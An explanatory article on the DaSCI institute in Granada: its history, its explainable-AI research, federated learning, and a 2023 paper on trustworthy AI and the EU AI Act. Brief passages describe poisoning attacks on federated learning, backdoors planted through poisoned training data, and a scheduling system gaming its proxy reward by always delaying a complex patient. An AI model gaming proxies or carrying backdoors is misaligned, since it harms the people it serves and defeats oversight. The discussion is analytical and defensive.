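# The DaSCI Institute in Granada and Its Research on Trustworthy AI

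## How the institute was founded and how it is organised, 2017 to 2026

The Andalusian Research Institute in Data Science and Computational Intelligence (DaSCI) is a joint institute of the universities of Granada, Jaén and Córdoba in southern Spain. Francisco Herrera, a computer scientist at Granada, founded it and directed it until May 2026, when Isaac Triguero succeeded him. The institute's members study methods for learning from data and applications of AI in medicine and industry. Since about 2019 they have also studied what European policy calls trustworthy AI, meaning AI that is lawful, ethical and robust throughout its life cycle. Some members set out their view of trustworthy AI in a 2023 paper, "Connecting the dots in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence".

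### The founding dates

The institute was proposed in 2017, and Granada approved it that year, but Córdoba had no part in either step. In *Presentation*, the director's welcome on the institute's website, Triguero dates the founding to 2017 and calls it a joint initiative of all three universities, which is a fair simplification.

Four research groups, two at Granada and two at Jaén, wrote the proposal. They collected their membership figures on 9 February 2017, and Universidad de Jaén posted notice of the document on 18 May (*Memoria creación Instituto Andaluz Interuniversitario DaSCI*, 2017). Granada's governing council approved the creation of the institute on 30 October, and the university published the full proposal in its bulletin on 8 November as *Creación del Instituto Andaluz Interuniversitario en Data Science and Computational Intelligence* (2017). Jaén's social council, which gives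 outside interests a say in the university, as in other Spanish public universities, also gave a favourable opinion. Universidad de Jaén's minutes list that vote alongside the approval of new master's degrees for 2018/19, so it probably took place in 2017 or early 2018.

DaSCI's own council adopted the institute's first operating rules on 5 June 2018, and the University of Granada's governing council approved them on 5 November, according to the university's *Reglamento de funcionamiento del Instituto Andaluz Interuniversitario DaSCI* (2018). On 5 June 2019, DaSCI reported in *The Andalusian Council of Universities (CAU) has approved the creation* (2019) that the council, which coordinates the region's universities, had approved the institute's creation. The report cited a press release from the regional government's office in Jaén. DaSCI therefore had a council and rules before it announced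 the approval, but the vote itself may have taken place earlier than the report, so it is unclear whether the rules also preceded the approval.

Under the region's universities act, as the Junta de Andalucía (the regional government) restated it in its gazette in 2022, the regional cabinet also authorises the creation of bodies like DaSCI. There should therefore be a decree authorising DaSCI, but a search found none, so the date of its legal creation is unclear.

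Córdoba joined the institute through a revision of its rules. The institute's council adopted the new text on 1 October 2020 and Granada's governing council approved it on 25 November, according to Universidad de Granada's *Modificación del Reglamento de funcionamiento interno del Instituto Andaluz Interuniversitario* (2020). Jaén approved it on 18 December and Córdoba on 26 September 2021, according to DaSCI's *Organization*, a web page from Herrera's time as director. That page also gives 1 October 2020 as the date of the vote by Granada's governing council. This looks like a mistake, since the university's own bulletin gives that date for the adoption by the institute's council.

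### Four groups, five research areas

The largest founding group was Herrera's own at Granada, SCI²S (Soft Computing and Intelligent Information Systems), which dates from 2001 and had more than 40 researchers in seven laboratories. Granada's other group, SiPBA (Signal Processing and Biomedical Applications), had ten active members under Juan Manuel Górriz and analysed brain scans for signs of Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. The Jaén groups were SIMiDat (Intelligent Systems and Data Mining), led by María José del Jesus, and Sinbad² (Intelligent Systems Based on Fuzzy Decision Analysis), led by Luis Martínez, whose members worked on decision support and recommender systems. SCI²S already published often with both Jaén groups, so the institute formalised a collaboration that largely existed.

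The founders asked for little money: €84,000 a year, of which Granada was to pay €60,000 and Jaén €24,000. They divided the research into five areas:

- data science and big data
- computational intelligence
- social media mining
- decision making and information technologies
- applications, which ranged from medical diagnosis and forensic identification to biometrics, marketing models and railway maintenance

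Computational intelligence, part of the institute's name, is a family of AI methods inspired by nature and human language. One of its three branches is neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units that combine incoming signals and pass on a result. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between units until the network's outputs fit a set of examples. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers.

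Fuzzy systems work with vague words. An ordinary set either contains a thing or does not, while a fuzzy set assigns it a degree of membership between 0 and 1 (a function μ: X → [0, 1]). Someone 1.78 metres tall might belong to the set "tall" to degree 0.6 and to "medium height" to degree 0.4. A fuzzy system uses such words in rules like "if the fever is high and the pulse is fast, then the risk is serious", applies each rule to the degree that its condition holds, and combines the conclusions.

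Evolutionary algorithms search for good solutions to problems that exact methods solve too slowly or not at all. They start from a population of candidate solutions. Over many rounds, they select the better candidates, recombine and randomly alter them, and replace some of the old population with the offspring. The final solution is usually good but not guaranteed to be the best.

Fuzzy systems matter most for what came later, because a doctor can read a fuzzy rule and disagree with it, which nobody can do with the millions of connection strengths in a deep network. The founders' research lines in the Universidad de Granada's text include studying how far a fuzzy system can stay interpretable to an expert without losing too much accuracy. They also wanted data mining that presents its findings in understandable form. In the part on business models, they observed that managers often ignore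 the results of complex models because they neither trust nor understand them. They proposed better validation and calibration, helped by visual displays and descriptions in words.

That is the closest the proposal comes to explainable AI, the field that tries to make a model's workings or decisions understandable to a given audience. The term does not appear in the chapters on aims, research lines, activities, governance and budget, which also contain nothing on AI ethics, privacy or who is responsible for a system's mistakes. The outreach plan does mention social responsibility and gender equality in science, as part of attracting young people to research. The omission is clearest in the planned applications, which included biometric identification and detecting weapons in video. The founders listed the open problems in biometrics as efficiency, scalability, reliability and accuracy. Remote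 biometric identification is now among the uses that the European Union's 2024 AI Act restricts most tightly. Trustworthy AI was therefore not part of the institute's founding purpose, though few computer scientists drafting such a proposal in 2017 would have written it very differently.

### From five areas to four pillars

In April 2019, a group of experts appointed by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Under the guidelines, AI should be lawful, ethical, and robust in both a technical and a social sense. From these principles the group derived seven requirements: human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency, which includes explainability; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental wellbeing; and accountability. The guidelines had no legal force, but they gave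 researchers a vocabulary and a checklist, and DaSCI's later work relies heavily on the checklist.

The institute's formal structure took longer to change. The 2018 rules had already reduced the five areas to three: data science and big data, computational intelligence, and applications. Social media mining and decision making were no longer separate areas, though the people stayed. Luis Martínez and Enrique Herrera-Viedma, who coordinated decision making in 2017, are later listed as coordinators of computational intelligence. The revised rules of 2020 came a year and a half after the European guidelines but kept the same three areas. They also kept the four general aims of 2017, which are to advance science, make companies more competitive, improve the region's image and bring science closer to society. The organisation page that mentions Córdoba's approval of September 2021 still lists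 three areas.

By 2026 the institute had four pillars, which Triguero names as data science, computational intelligence, applications, and "Trustworthy AI and General-Purpose AI Systems". A general-purpose AI system can do a range of tasks, including some it wasn't specifically trained for. The trustworthy AI pillar did not exist in 2017, but it gave a name to work already under way, since DaSCI's researchers had been publishing on explainability from 2019.

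### Directors and governing bodies

The rectors of the three universities, or their delegates, form the governing board, which appoints the director and approves the budget. The institute's council, made up mainly of its permanent academics, proposes the director and approves the research areas, so the researchers formally decide on changes such as the fourth pillar.

Herrera left office on 15 May 2026, according to the Universidad de Granada's list of departures, *Ceses (2 de julio de 2026)* (2026). Triguero took over the next day, according to the matching list of appointments, *Nombramientos (1 de julio de 2026)* (2026). María Victoria Luzón replaced Rosana Montes as secretary at the same time. Neither list gives a reason for the changes. The founders had proposed four-year terms with one consecutive re-election, and two terms counted from the spring of 2018 would end at about this time,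 so the most likely explanation is that Herrera had reached the term limit.

His successor, Isaac Triguero, also trained at Granada, where he took his doctorate in 2014 with a thesis on evolutionary algorithms for preparing data. He held a post at Ghent, taught at Nottingham from 2016 and returned to Granada in 2022. His DaSCI staff profile, *Isaac Triguero Velázquez*, lists general-purpose AI first among his research interests, which also include explainable AI and federated learning, a way for many institutions to train one model without sharing their data. He co-leads three funded projects on general-purpose systems.

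### Size, money and reputation

In early 2017 the founders counted 49 researchers with doctorates at Granada and Jaén, 12 more at other universities in Spain and abroad, and 20 researchers in training. The institute now has more than 100 researchers and 150 doctoral students, according to Triguero. Part of that growth came from Córdoba. Triguero also puts funding at €17 million from more than 60 competitive projects, but doesn't say over how many years. That sum can't be compared with the €84,000 of 2017, which was a core budget for the institute's own activities and didn't include the founding groups' project grants.

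The institute has its own headquarters in Granada, the UGR-AI Building on the health sciences campus, and more than 25,000 teraflops of computing capacity on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which researchers train neural networks. A teraflop is a trillion arithmetic operations per second. The institute's capacity is equivalent to about 25 of Nvidia's H100 chips if the figure refers to 16-bit precision, or about 370 if it refers to ordinary 32-bit precision. This is much more than the institute had in 2017, when its inventory consisted mostly of clusters of conventional processors and included eight graphics boards, but far less than a company needs to train a leading language model. That may not matter much for an institute that studies how to explain, test and audit AI, but it does mean that its researchers mostly have to study the largest models as outsiders.

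For 2022 to 2025, Triguero reports more than 600 publications and 15,000 citations, with 85% of the articles in journals in the top quarter of their field. That is around 25 citations per publication, though a few highly cited papers can raise such a mean considerably. The field-weighted citation impact is 2.54, where 1 is the world average for work of the same field, age and type. When the institute was founded, its researchers' citation records varied widely. Of the 49 founding doctors at Granada and Jaén, only Herrera and Herrera-Viedma had an h-index of 60 or more (at least 60 papers with at least 60 citations each), while 32 had one below 20.

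All of this is the institute's own account. The most readily available outside measures also count citations, which cannot establish whether the research is right or useful. Thomson Reuters' 2016 list of the 108 most cited researchers in computer science included three SCI²S members, Herrera, Herrera-Viedma and Salvador García. Canal UGR, the university's news service, counted 187 Granada researchers in Stanford University's ranking of influential scientists in *La Universidad de Granada bate por cuarto año consecutivo su récord* (2026). It singled out AI as a particular strength, but the total covers the whole university.

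DaSCI also has an advisory council to assess its research. Under the 2020 rules, the council's eight voting members are the three universities' vice-rectors for research, two technology experts from the region's companies and three outside researchers, at least two of them from foreign institutions. People with no stake in the universities or the local economy are therefore a minority on the council.

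### Companies and partners

One of the institute's founding aims was to make companies more competitive, and its groups already had experience of this. Between 2011 and 2016 they held 23 research contracts and 62 publicly funded projects. Members working on forensic identification had patented a method for matching a skull to photographs of a missing person and had started a company based on it. More recently, DaSCI's researchers and the firm Panacea Cooperative Research built a system that estimates a person's legal age, where an error could harm the person assessed.

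The main channel for such work is AIR-Andalusia, a regional innovation hub for AI and robotics. According to DaSCI's *Digital Innovation Hub, AIR-Andalusia*, the hub's partners include universities, research centres, business associations, chambers of commerce, science parks, companies and technology clusters. Triguero is also co-principal investigator of the EU-funded Andalusian Digital Innovation Hub in AI and Robotics (AIRA). His best-known industrial contracts, with the energy company E.ON and the consumer goods maker Unilever, date from his years at Nottingham and are not DaSCI's.

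Two partnerships bear more directly on trustworthy AI. Granada worked with INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, to develop FLEX, a machine learning tool designed to protect users' privacy. DaSCI also runs an international summer school on explainable AI in Granada with ADIA Lab, an Abu Dhabi research laboratory supported by the emirate's sovereign wealth fund. The school was first held in 2024. For the second edition, from 19 to 30 May 2025, DaSCI invited master's and doctoral students from Europe and the Middle East and planned fewer sessions than in 2024 so that each could go into more depth.

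## Explaining models and protecting data: the technical research from 2019

DaSCI's research on explainable AI (XAI) builds on a long survey of the field. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) sorted about 400 earlier works and proposed a definition that the institute's members still use. The journal *Information Fusion* published the survey in 2020. Only four of the twelve authors, including Herrera, were at DaSCI. The others worked at the research centre Tecnalia, the telephone company Telefónica and other institutions in Spain and France.

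### A definition that depends on the audience

The authors found no agreement on what "explainable" meant. They define an AI as explainable to a given audience if it produces details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy for that audience to understand. A table of numerical weights may therefore explain a credit model to the statistician who built it but not to the loan applicant. Presentation matters too, even for logistic regression, a simple statistical model that weights its inputs and adds them up. In one study they cite, people estimated outcomes correctly in 10% of cases when they received the results as probabilities, and in 46% when they received natural frequencies, such as "8 in every 100 patients".

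This definition makes explainability hard to measure, because whether an explanation is clear to someone is a question for psychology. The paper acknowledges this and calls for metrics, but leaves their design to the field. A more serious problem is that an explanation can be clear and wrong. The paper mentions an "approximation dilemma", in which an explanation has to be simple enough for its audience and still represent the model. But the definition doesn't explicitly require accuracy, and much of the later argument about XAI concerns that omission.

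The survey separates transparent models, which people can understand as they are, from black-box models, which have visible inputs and outputs but internal workings that people cannot readily understand. There are three levels of transparency, and a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of questions, can be at any of them. A small tree is "simulatable" because a person can work through it in their head. A larger tree is "decomposable" if a person can't do that but can still follow each branch. A tree is only "algorithmically transparent" if it has so many branches and such complicated inputs that only mathematical analysis can show how it gets from input to output. Each level includes the weaker ones. Deep neural networks are not transparent at any of these levels, and neither are ensembles of hundreds of trees that vote, although each tree might be readable on its own.

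Fuzzy systems, the institute's old speciality, also count as transparent if they are small enough. Adding rules usually improves accuracy but makes the system harder to read.

For black boxes, researchers have to add an explanation afterwards ("post hoc"). The survey lists text, pictures, typical examples, simplified copies of the model, explanations of one small region of its behaviour, and scores for the relevance of each input. Two methods dominate the later DaSCI papers:

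- LIME changes an input many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results.
- SHAP borrows from game theory. It treats the input features as players who share a payoff, and credits each feature with its average effect on the prediction over all the orders in which the features could join.

The authors also endorse other researchers' advice to consider an interpretable model first and choose a black-box model only when its extra power suits the problem.

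### A worked case: the façades of MonuMAI

Another response to the black-box problem is to build expert knowledge into the network. Díaz-Rodríguez, Lamas and colleagues (2021), in *EXplainable Neural-Symbolic Learning (X-NeSyL) methodology to fuse deep learning representations*, tried this on MonuMAI, a set of 1,092 photographs of historic façades, most of which came from a smartphone app for the public. Art experts had labelled each façade as Hispanic-Muslim, Gothic, Renaissance or Baroque, and had marked 4,583 architectural elements of fourteen kinds. The method works as follows:

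1. The researchers write the experts' knowledge as a graph. Each pair of element and style gets +1 if the element is typical of the style and −1 if not. A horseshoe arch gets +1 for Hispanic-Muslim only, while a rounded arch gets +1 for both Renaissance and Baroque.
2. A neural network finds the elements in a photograph and gives each a confidence score. Adding up the scores for each kind of element produces a list of fourteen numbers.
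3. A second, much smaller network predicts the style from those fourteen numbers alone.
4. SHAP calculates how far each element pushed the prediction towards or away from each style.
5. The training procedure compares the SHAP values with the graph. If K is the graph's value and S the SHAP value, the misattribution is β = max(0, −K × S). The detector's error on that element then counts 1 + β times as much in further training.

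Suppose a Baroque façade has a twisted "solomonic" column, which is typical of Baroque (K = +1), but SHAP gives the column −0.2 for that style. Then β is 0.2, and the detector's error on the column is multiplied by 1 + β, or 1.2. One variant applies the largest weight in a photograph to every element in it, and others replace 1 + β with e^β. All of them correct the detector, although the misattribution shows up in the small network that comes after it. The authors mention correcting that network directly but did not try it.

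To measure the remaining mismatch, the researchers draw a graph for each test photograph. They link an element to a style if the element is present and pushes the prediction towards that style, or if it is absent and its absence counts against that style. They then count the links that conflict with the experts' graph, so 0 means full agreement. In one photograph, the detector found a rounded arch and, with low confidence, a trefoil arch. The rounded arch pushed the prediction slightly towards Baroque, and the absence of a horseshoe arch counted against Hispanic-Muslim, both of which fit the experts' graph. But the trefoil arch, a Gothic element, pushed the prediction towards Renaissance, which is a mismatch.

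The authors repeated the experiment on PASCAL-Part, a set of everyday photographs with labels for parts such as wheels and legs.

| Correction during training | MonuMAI accuracy | MonuMAI mismatch | PASCAL-Part accuracy | PASCAL-Part mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.8% | 0.93 | 82.4% | 0.45 |
| Linear, per element | 86.3% | 0.69 | 79.7% | 0.65 |
| Exponential, per element | 88.6% | 1.16 | 81.0% | 0.55 |
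| Linear, whole image | 87.2% | 0.55 | 80.3% | 0.42 |
| Exponential, whole image | 88.6% | 1.09 | 82.7% | 0.56 |

The main result is that mismatch on MonuMAI fell from 0.93 to 0.55 without reducing accuracy. The improvement is real by the authors' measure, but fragile. Both exponential variants made the mismatch worse, and on PASCAL-Part only one of the four corrections reduced it, by 0.03. The MonuMAI test set has only about 220 photographs, so the rise in accuracy from 86.8% to 87.2% amounts to one more photograph classified correctly.

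The evidence that detecting elements helps is somewhat stronger. ResNet-101, an ordinary image classifier, got 84.9% on MonuMAI, while the two-stage system reached 90.4% with a better detector and no SHAP correction. However, the detector had also been trained on thousands of hand-marked elements, and ResNet-101 had not. On PASCAL-Part, ResNet-101 did better than the two-stage system, with 87.2%. The authors plausibly attribute this to the labels, because a car and a bus have the same list of parts and "leg" covers both people and sheep.

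The mismatch score measures how well an explanation agrees with experts, not how accurately it describes the model. It covers only the step from elements to style, so it doesn't explain why the detector took a certain patch of stone for an arch. The experts' graph also leaves out much of what experts know. When the researchers classified façades by adding up the typical elements for each style, without a second network, accuracy fell to 54.8%.

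### Scoring an explanation against the model

Most applications have no expert graph to compare with. Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera (2022), in *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models*, compared explanations with the model itself. LIME and SHAP both replace the black box f, in the neighbourhood of an input x, with a linear function g(x) = Ax + B, whose coefficients serve as the explanation. REVEL scores g in five ways:

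- Local concordance is 1 − |f(x) − g(x)| / C, where C is the largest possible distance between two sets of class probabilities. A score of 1 means that f and g agree exactly on the input.
- Local fidelity is the average of the same score over many slightly altered inputs.
- Prescriptivity tests a prediction. The researchers remove the features that g ranks as most important until g changes its answer, and check whether f has changed in the same way.
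- Conciseness is high when a few features carry most of the weight.
- Robustness is the similarity between repeated explanations of one input. It turns negative if they contradict each other.

The authors tested the measures on networks that classify images from four standard datasets of small photographs, clothing and handwritten characters. They cut each image into square patches and greyed out different selections of them. They used patches partly to reduce computation, since exact SHAP values for F features require 2^F runs of the model, or 2^50,176 runs if each pixel of a 224 × 224 image is a feature. For the main comparison, they used 64 patches and up to 800 runs.

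SHAP gave the most repeatable explanations but did poorly on prescriptivity, especially in its local version. LIME performed better away from the original image, so the authors preferred it for image classification. They attributed SHAP's repeatability to its sampling almost the same altered images every time. A method can thus score high on robustness by sampling little variety, and one that returned the same explanation for every model would score a perfect 1. With more patches, LIME imitated the model better near the original image, but its explanations became less repeatable and its prescriptivity fell.

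REVEL fills part of the gap left by the 2019 survey because it can expose explanations that are clear but wrong. However, the experiments included no human subjects, and none of the five scores depends on the audience, even though the institute's definition does.

### The critics and Herrera's answers

By 2023 there was a body of published criticism of XAI. Herrera reviewed several of the objections in *Attentiveness on criticisms and definition about Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Freiesleben and König argued that many methods serve no stated purpose and that researchers favour intuitive explanations over accurate ones. They also pointed out that LIME and SHAP test models on inputs unlike anything in the training data, where models are unreliable, a criticism that also applies to REVEL's greyed-out images. Weber and colleagues found too little evidence for the common claim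 that explanations make people trust AI.

Huang and Marques-Silva made the more technical objection that Shapley values, which SHAP estimates, can mislead about which features matter. In a simple example, a lender's model approves anyone who has a high income or no debts. If the four combinations of income and debt are equally common, the model approves three in four applicants. It approves an applicant who has a high income and debts, and would also approve her if she had no debts.

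The Shapley values average each fact's effect over the two possible orders of revealing them. If income comes first, the chance of approval rises from 0.75 to 1, and the debts then change nothing. If the debts come first, the chance falls from 0.75 to 0.5, and income then raises it to 1. The average effect is (0.25 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.375 for income and (0 − 0.25) / 2 = −0.125 for the debts. The debts therefore count against her in the explanation, although they made no difference to her case. A defender of SHAP can fairly reply that the figure correctly answers another question, about how debts affect approval when the income is still unknown, but an applicant is unlikely to guess that this was the question.

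Herrera accepts much of the criticism. He agrees that XAI lacks a shared definition and a settled method of evaluation, and that each study should state why and for what purpose it explains something. He suggests that the field converge on the 2019 definition. He also recommends moving beyond scores for single features, towards explanations that use familiar concepts or typical examples, and proposes judging the field's maturity by its practicality, governance and auditability. He concedes that the evidence may not support a universal claim about trust, but still maintains, without citing an experiment that would settle the question, that people need to understand the reasons in settings such as medicine and finance.

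Herrera does not answer the Shapley objection. He quotes the two critics' warning against using SHAP scores in high-risk settings, but later in the same paper says SHAP helps validate a model's decisions. The objection matters for the institute's own work because X-NeSyL uses SHAP both to correct the network and to score the result.

He also did not resolve the risk that an explanation makes people rely on an AI system even when the system is wrong. His later papers address this risk. In *Reflections and attentiveness on eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2025), Herrera concluded that XAI must get people to engage mentally with explanations. In *Co-Explainers* (2026), Herrera, García and colleagues went further and argued that static, one-shot explanations suit joint work between people and AI poorly, and that explanations should develop over repeated exchanges. *Co-Explainers* is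 a position paper, so the idea still needs testing.

Some critics would rather replace XAI than repair it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) calls for an "overdue paradigm shift" that would separate research on faithful technical analysis of models from research on systems for particular communities of users. The separation has some merit. The 2019 definition requires a single explanation to describe a model and satisfy an audience, but the DaSCI experiments measured agreement with experts in one case and with the model in the other, never both together.

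### Explaining language models

Large language models can produce a fluent reason for anything, which makes the difference between a clear explanation and a correct one harder to ignore. In *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, Herrera (2025) uses four criteria to judge explanations of their output. A *faithful* explanation reflects how the model arrived at the output, a *truthful* one fits the facts, a *plausible* one convinces its audience, and a *contrastive* one makes clear why the model gave this answer and not another. The criteria can conflict, and the danger is an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful. The 2019 definition did not require faithfulness, yet Herrera repeats it unchanged.

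His main example is an invented loan refusal. The SHAP values are −0.35 for a credit score of 580, −0.25 for an income of $25,000, −0.15 for existing debt and +0.10 for length of employment. A chatbot turns these into a readable answer that attributes the refusal to the credit score and income, and mentions the employment as a point in the applicant's favour. When the applicant asks about a higher income, the chatbot replies that about $43,000 would probably lead to approval.

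Herrera uses the exchange to show the strengths of such explanations, but it shows the danger equally well. The answer mentions employment but leaves out debt, which weighed more. The four SHAP values also contain no income threshold. Finding one would require running the loan model again with different incomes, and the example doesn't include that step. The language model only puts the explanation of a separate loan model into words, so the example has little bearing on how to explain a language model's own decisions.

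On that harder question, Herrera accepts that some opacity will remain. He follows the philosopher Florian Boge in separating the opacity of training, which better records of data and settings can reduce, from the opacity of how networks encode knowledge in their weights, which he regards as irreducible. He proposes managing the opacity that remains through logs, explanations adapted to each person's role, and ways to challenge a decision. This is sensible, but procedures cannot fully make up for unfaithful explanations, because an applicant who relies on one to challenge a refusal will be disputing the wrong reasons.

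### Federated learning and its weak point

Explanations can also expose what a model has learned. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues warned that outsiders who can explain a model's inner relations may compromise the privacy of its training data. DaSCI's main line of work on privacy, federated learning, starts earlier, with the training itself. For a group of hospitals that train one model together, a typical round goes like this:

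1. A central server sends the current model to the hospitals.
2. Each hospital trains its copy for a while on its own patient records.
3. The hospitals send back the changed parameters and keep the records.
4. The server averages the parameters, usually giving more weight to hospitals with more records. If hospital k has n_k of the n records and returns parameters w_k, the new model is w = Σ (n_k / n) w_k.

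The server then sends out the new model, and the next round begins.

*Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues, 2022) examines at length how this arrangement can be attacked. Attackers can threaten privacy by trying to work out from the shared parameters what the records contain. A dishonest participant can also attack the model's integrity by returning parameters that make the shared model worse or make it fail on certain inputs. Because the server cannot look at the participants' data, a restriction that protects patients, it has trouble telling such an update from an honest one.

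A common defence replaces the average with a statistic that extreme values hardly affect, such as the median. Suppose that nine of ten equally large hospitals propose to change a parameter by about +1, and the tenth sends −50. The average is −4.1, so a single hospital has reversed the direction of learning, while the median is still about +1. However, a hospital with unusual patients may send unusual updates in good faith, and a server that uses the median will largely ignore them. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues ran extensive experiments with attacks and defences, and drew up guidelines for choosing a defence according to the category of attack. An operator therefore has to decide in advance which attacks to expect. Defences can also conflict with privacy, because the server normally has to see each hospital's update separately to take a median, while some of the strongest privacy techniques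 let it see only the total.

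## The 2023 paper "Connecting the dots in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence"

Explanation methods and federated learning each serve one or two of the seven requirements for trustworthy AI. In *Connecting the Dots in Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Díaz-Rodríguez, Del Ser and colleagues (2023) asked what it would take to meet all seven and prove it to a regulator. The paper is part survey and part position paper, with no experiments, so its value depends on its definitions and arguments.

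Three of the paper's six authors, Natalia Díaz-Rodríguez, Enrique Herrera-Viedma and Francisco Herrera, were at DaSCI. Javier Del Ser worked at Tecnalia and the University of the Basque Country, and Mark Coeckelbergh is a philosopher at the University of Vienna. Marcos López de Prado was at Cornell University, Khalifa University and ADIA Lab, which later partnered with DaSCI on the summer school. The six posted a first version in May 2023, revised it in June while the European Parliament was still amending the AI Act, and published it in *Information Fusion* that November. Tecnalia's research portal lists 584 Scopus citations for the paper.

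### The four axes

The authors arrange the subject along four "axes": ethical principles, the philosophy of AI ethics, regulation by level of risk, and the European expert group's pillars and requirements.

"Connecting the dots in trustworthy Artificial Intelligence" compares three lists of AI principles. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation has ten, Telefónica has five, and the European expert group has four: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explainability. The paper concludes that all three lists are based on human rights and keep decisions and responsibility with people. That is roughly true, but the lists differ on accountability. UNESCO says it should be possible to hold a person or an existing legal entity responsible at every stage of a system's life. Telefónica's five principles, as the paper presents them, don't mention who is responsible for mistakes.

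The philosophical axis sets out tasks for philosophers rather than a theory. They should question assumptions about how close AI is to human intelligence, look at what AI does today, discuss its concrete harms, examine policy, and ask whether AI deserves so much attention compared with climate change and poverty. The most useful part is the example of a chatbot, built by many people, that encourages someone to take their own life. The authors think the company may owe the family an answer even though responsibility is hard to place. This duty to answer to the people affected is broader than legal liability, and it is missing from the authors' later formal account of accountability.

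### The AI Act in draft and in force

For the regulatory axis, the authors turn to the AI Act, which sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide, still describes the same levels:

- Unacceptable risk: the law bans the use. Social scoring and harmful manipulation are examples.
- High risk: the use is legal under strict duties. Examples are scoring exams, sorting job applications, deciding who gets a loan and assisting in surgery.
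- Limited risk: people must know that they are dealing with a machine or with synthetic content, as with chatbots and deepfakes.
- Minimal risk: the Act adds no duties. Spam filters and most video games belong here.

The paper uses the Commission's 2021 draft, which changed considerably before the law appeared in July 2024. The draft mostly treated emotion recognition as a limited risk, whereas the law bans it in workplaces and schools and generally treats it as high-risk elsewhere. The draft also listed assessing how likely a particular person is to commit a crime as high-risk, and the law now bans some forms of it. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026) explains that the Council and the Parliament also added a chapter on general-purpose models. The article numbers changed too. The paper cites Article 53 for regulatory sandboxes, but in the final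 law Article 53 sets out duties for the makers of general-purpose models.

As of December 2026, the duties on high-risk systems do not yet apply. The first bans took effect on 2 February 2025, the duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2025, and most other rules on 2 August 2026. The high-risk duties were meant to follow the same general timetable, but the EU postponed them in an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by their own safety laws.

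Parliament passed the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The law also banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026.

### What each requirement means, why it matters and how to meet it

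The authors put the same three questions to each of the seven requirements. Technical robustness means that a system performs about as well on unusual data as on typical data. It matters because conditions change after release and because some people will try to fool the system. To describe how far a system has got, the authors borrow a six-level scale from the researchers Pin-Yu Chen and Payel Das. Suppose that a model looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays:

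- **Level 0:** The developers have trained the model in the standard way and added no protection. Its confidence scores may still give some warning when an image is unlike those it learned from.
- **Level 1:** The model copes with changes in the data, such as a new scanner.
- **Level 2:** The developers have protected it against one particular threat, for example images that someone has subtly altered to fool it.
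- **Level 3:** The protection covers several threats, such as altered images, blurred images and misleading cues like a hospital's label in the corner.
- **Level 4:** The developers have proved the model robust against all known risks.
- **Level 5:** The model also reflects human values and users' feedback, and its robustness requirements grow to suit the context.

Level 1 alone covers several problems. Let x be the image and y the diagnosis. The distribution of images, P(x), may change when the hospital buys a scanner. The share of sick patients, P(y), may rise in winter. The relationship between them, P(y | x), may change if a new disease produces the same shadows as pneumonia, and a monitor that checks only the images would miss this. A factor that influences both image and diagnosis, such as the patients' ward, may also change. The authors recommend regular measurements while the system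 is in use, as well as simulated attacks.

The paper recommends that high-risk applications aim for level 5, which is a demanding but vague target. Up to level 4, the scale is based on the number of threats, and a tester can at least check the lower levels. Level 5 adds human values, and the paper's discussion of safety explains why nobody has a reliable test for those.

One obstacle is value learning, the problem of getting an AI system to represent things like happiness or a meaningful life. A model can learn to rate some situations as more pleasant than others, but the ratings come from its own learned utility function, and there is no ground truth to check them against. Developers therefore tend to use a measurable stand-in, which leads to "proxy gaming" because, by Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

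Suppose a hospital rewards a scheduling system for short average waits, and two patients arrive, a simple case who needs 10 minutes with the doctor and a complicated one who needs 60. The average wait is 30 minutes if the complicated case goes first (0 and 60) but only 5 if the simple case does (0 and 10). The system will put the complicated patient last every time, and if simple cases keep arriving, it may never get to her. The authors conclude that a model has to withstand attempts to exploit its proxy, but they don't say how.

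Safety also includes protection against backdoors, which an attacker plants by poisoning the training data. The model then behaves correctly except in situations the attacker has chosen. This is worse when many other systems are built on the same model and inherit the flaw. Finally, other people should be able to repeat a system's evaluation. The paper distinguishes "replicability" from "reproducibility", but in both definitions the second team builds its own tools, so an auditor who only reruns the maker's software achieves neither.

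They deal with the other six requirements in the same way:

| Requirement | What it means | Why it matters | How to meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People can supervise the system and overrule it | Systems can manipulate people or decide without them | A person intervenes in every decision cycle, oversees design and monitoring, or controls the system's overall use |
| Privacy and data governance | Developers protect personal data and control its quality and use | Digital records can reveal a person's religion or sexual orientation | Federated learning, computing on encrypted data, adding calibrated noise |
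| Transparency | The right information reaches each audience | Nobody can correct a system that they can't follow | Records of data and decisions, explanations, clear notice that a system is AI |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Everyone has access, and no group suffers from unfair bias | Models learn the prejudices in their data | Correcting the data, the training or the outputs |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | AI benefits present and future generations | Training large models takes a lot of energy | Smaller models, carbon calculators, renewable power |
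| Accountability | Someone answers for the results | People need a remedy for wrong decisions | Audits, risk assessments, reports of harm, ways to reverse a decision |

This is a useful overview, but the authors are sometimes too confident about the methods. They write that any of the three privacy techniques preserves the privacy of the people in the data, although DaSCI researchers had published a long survey of attacks on federated learning the year before.

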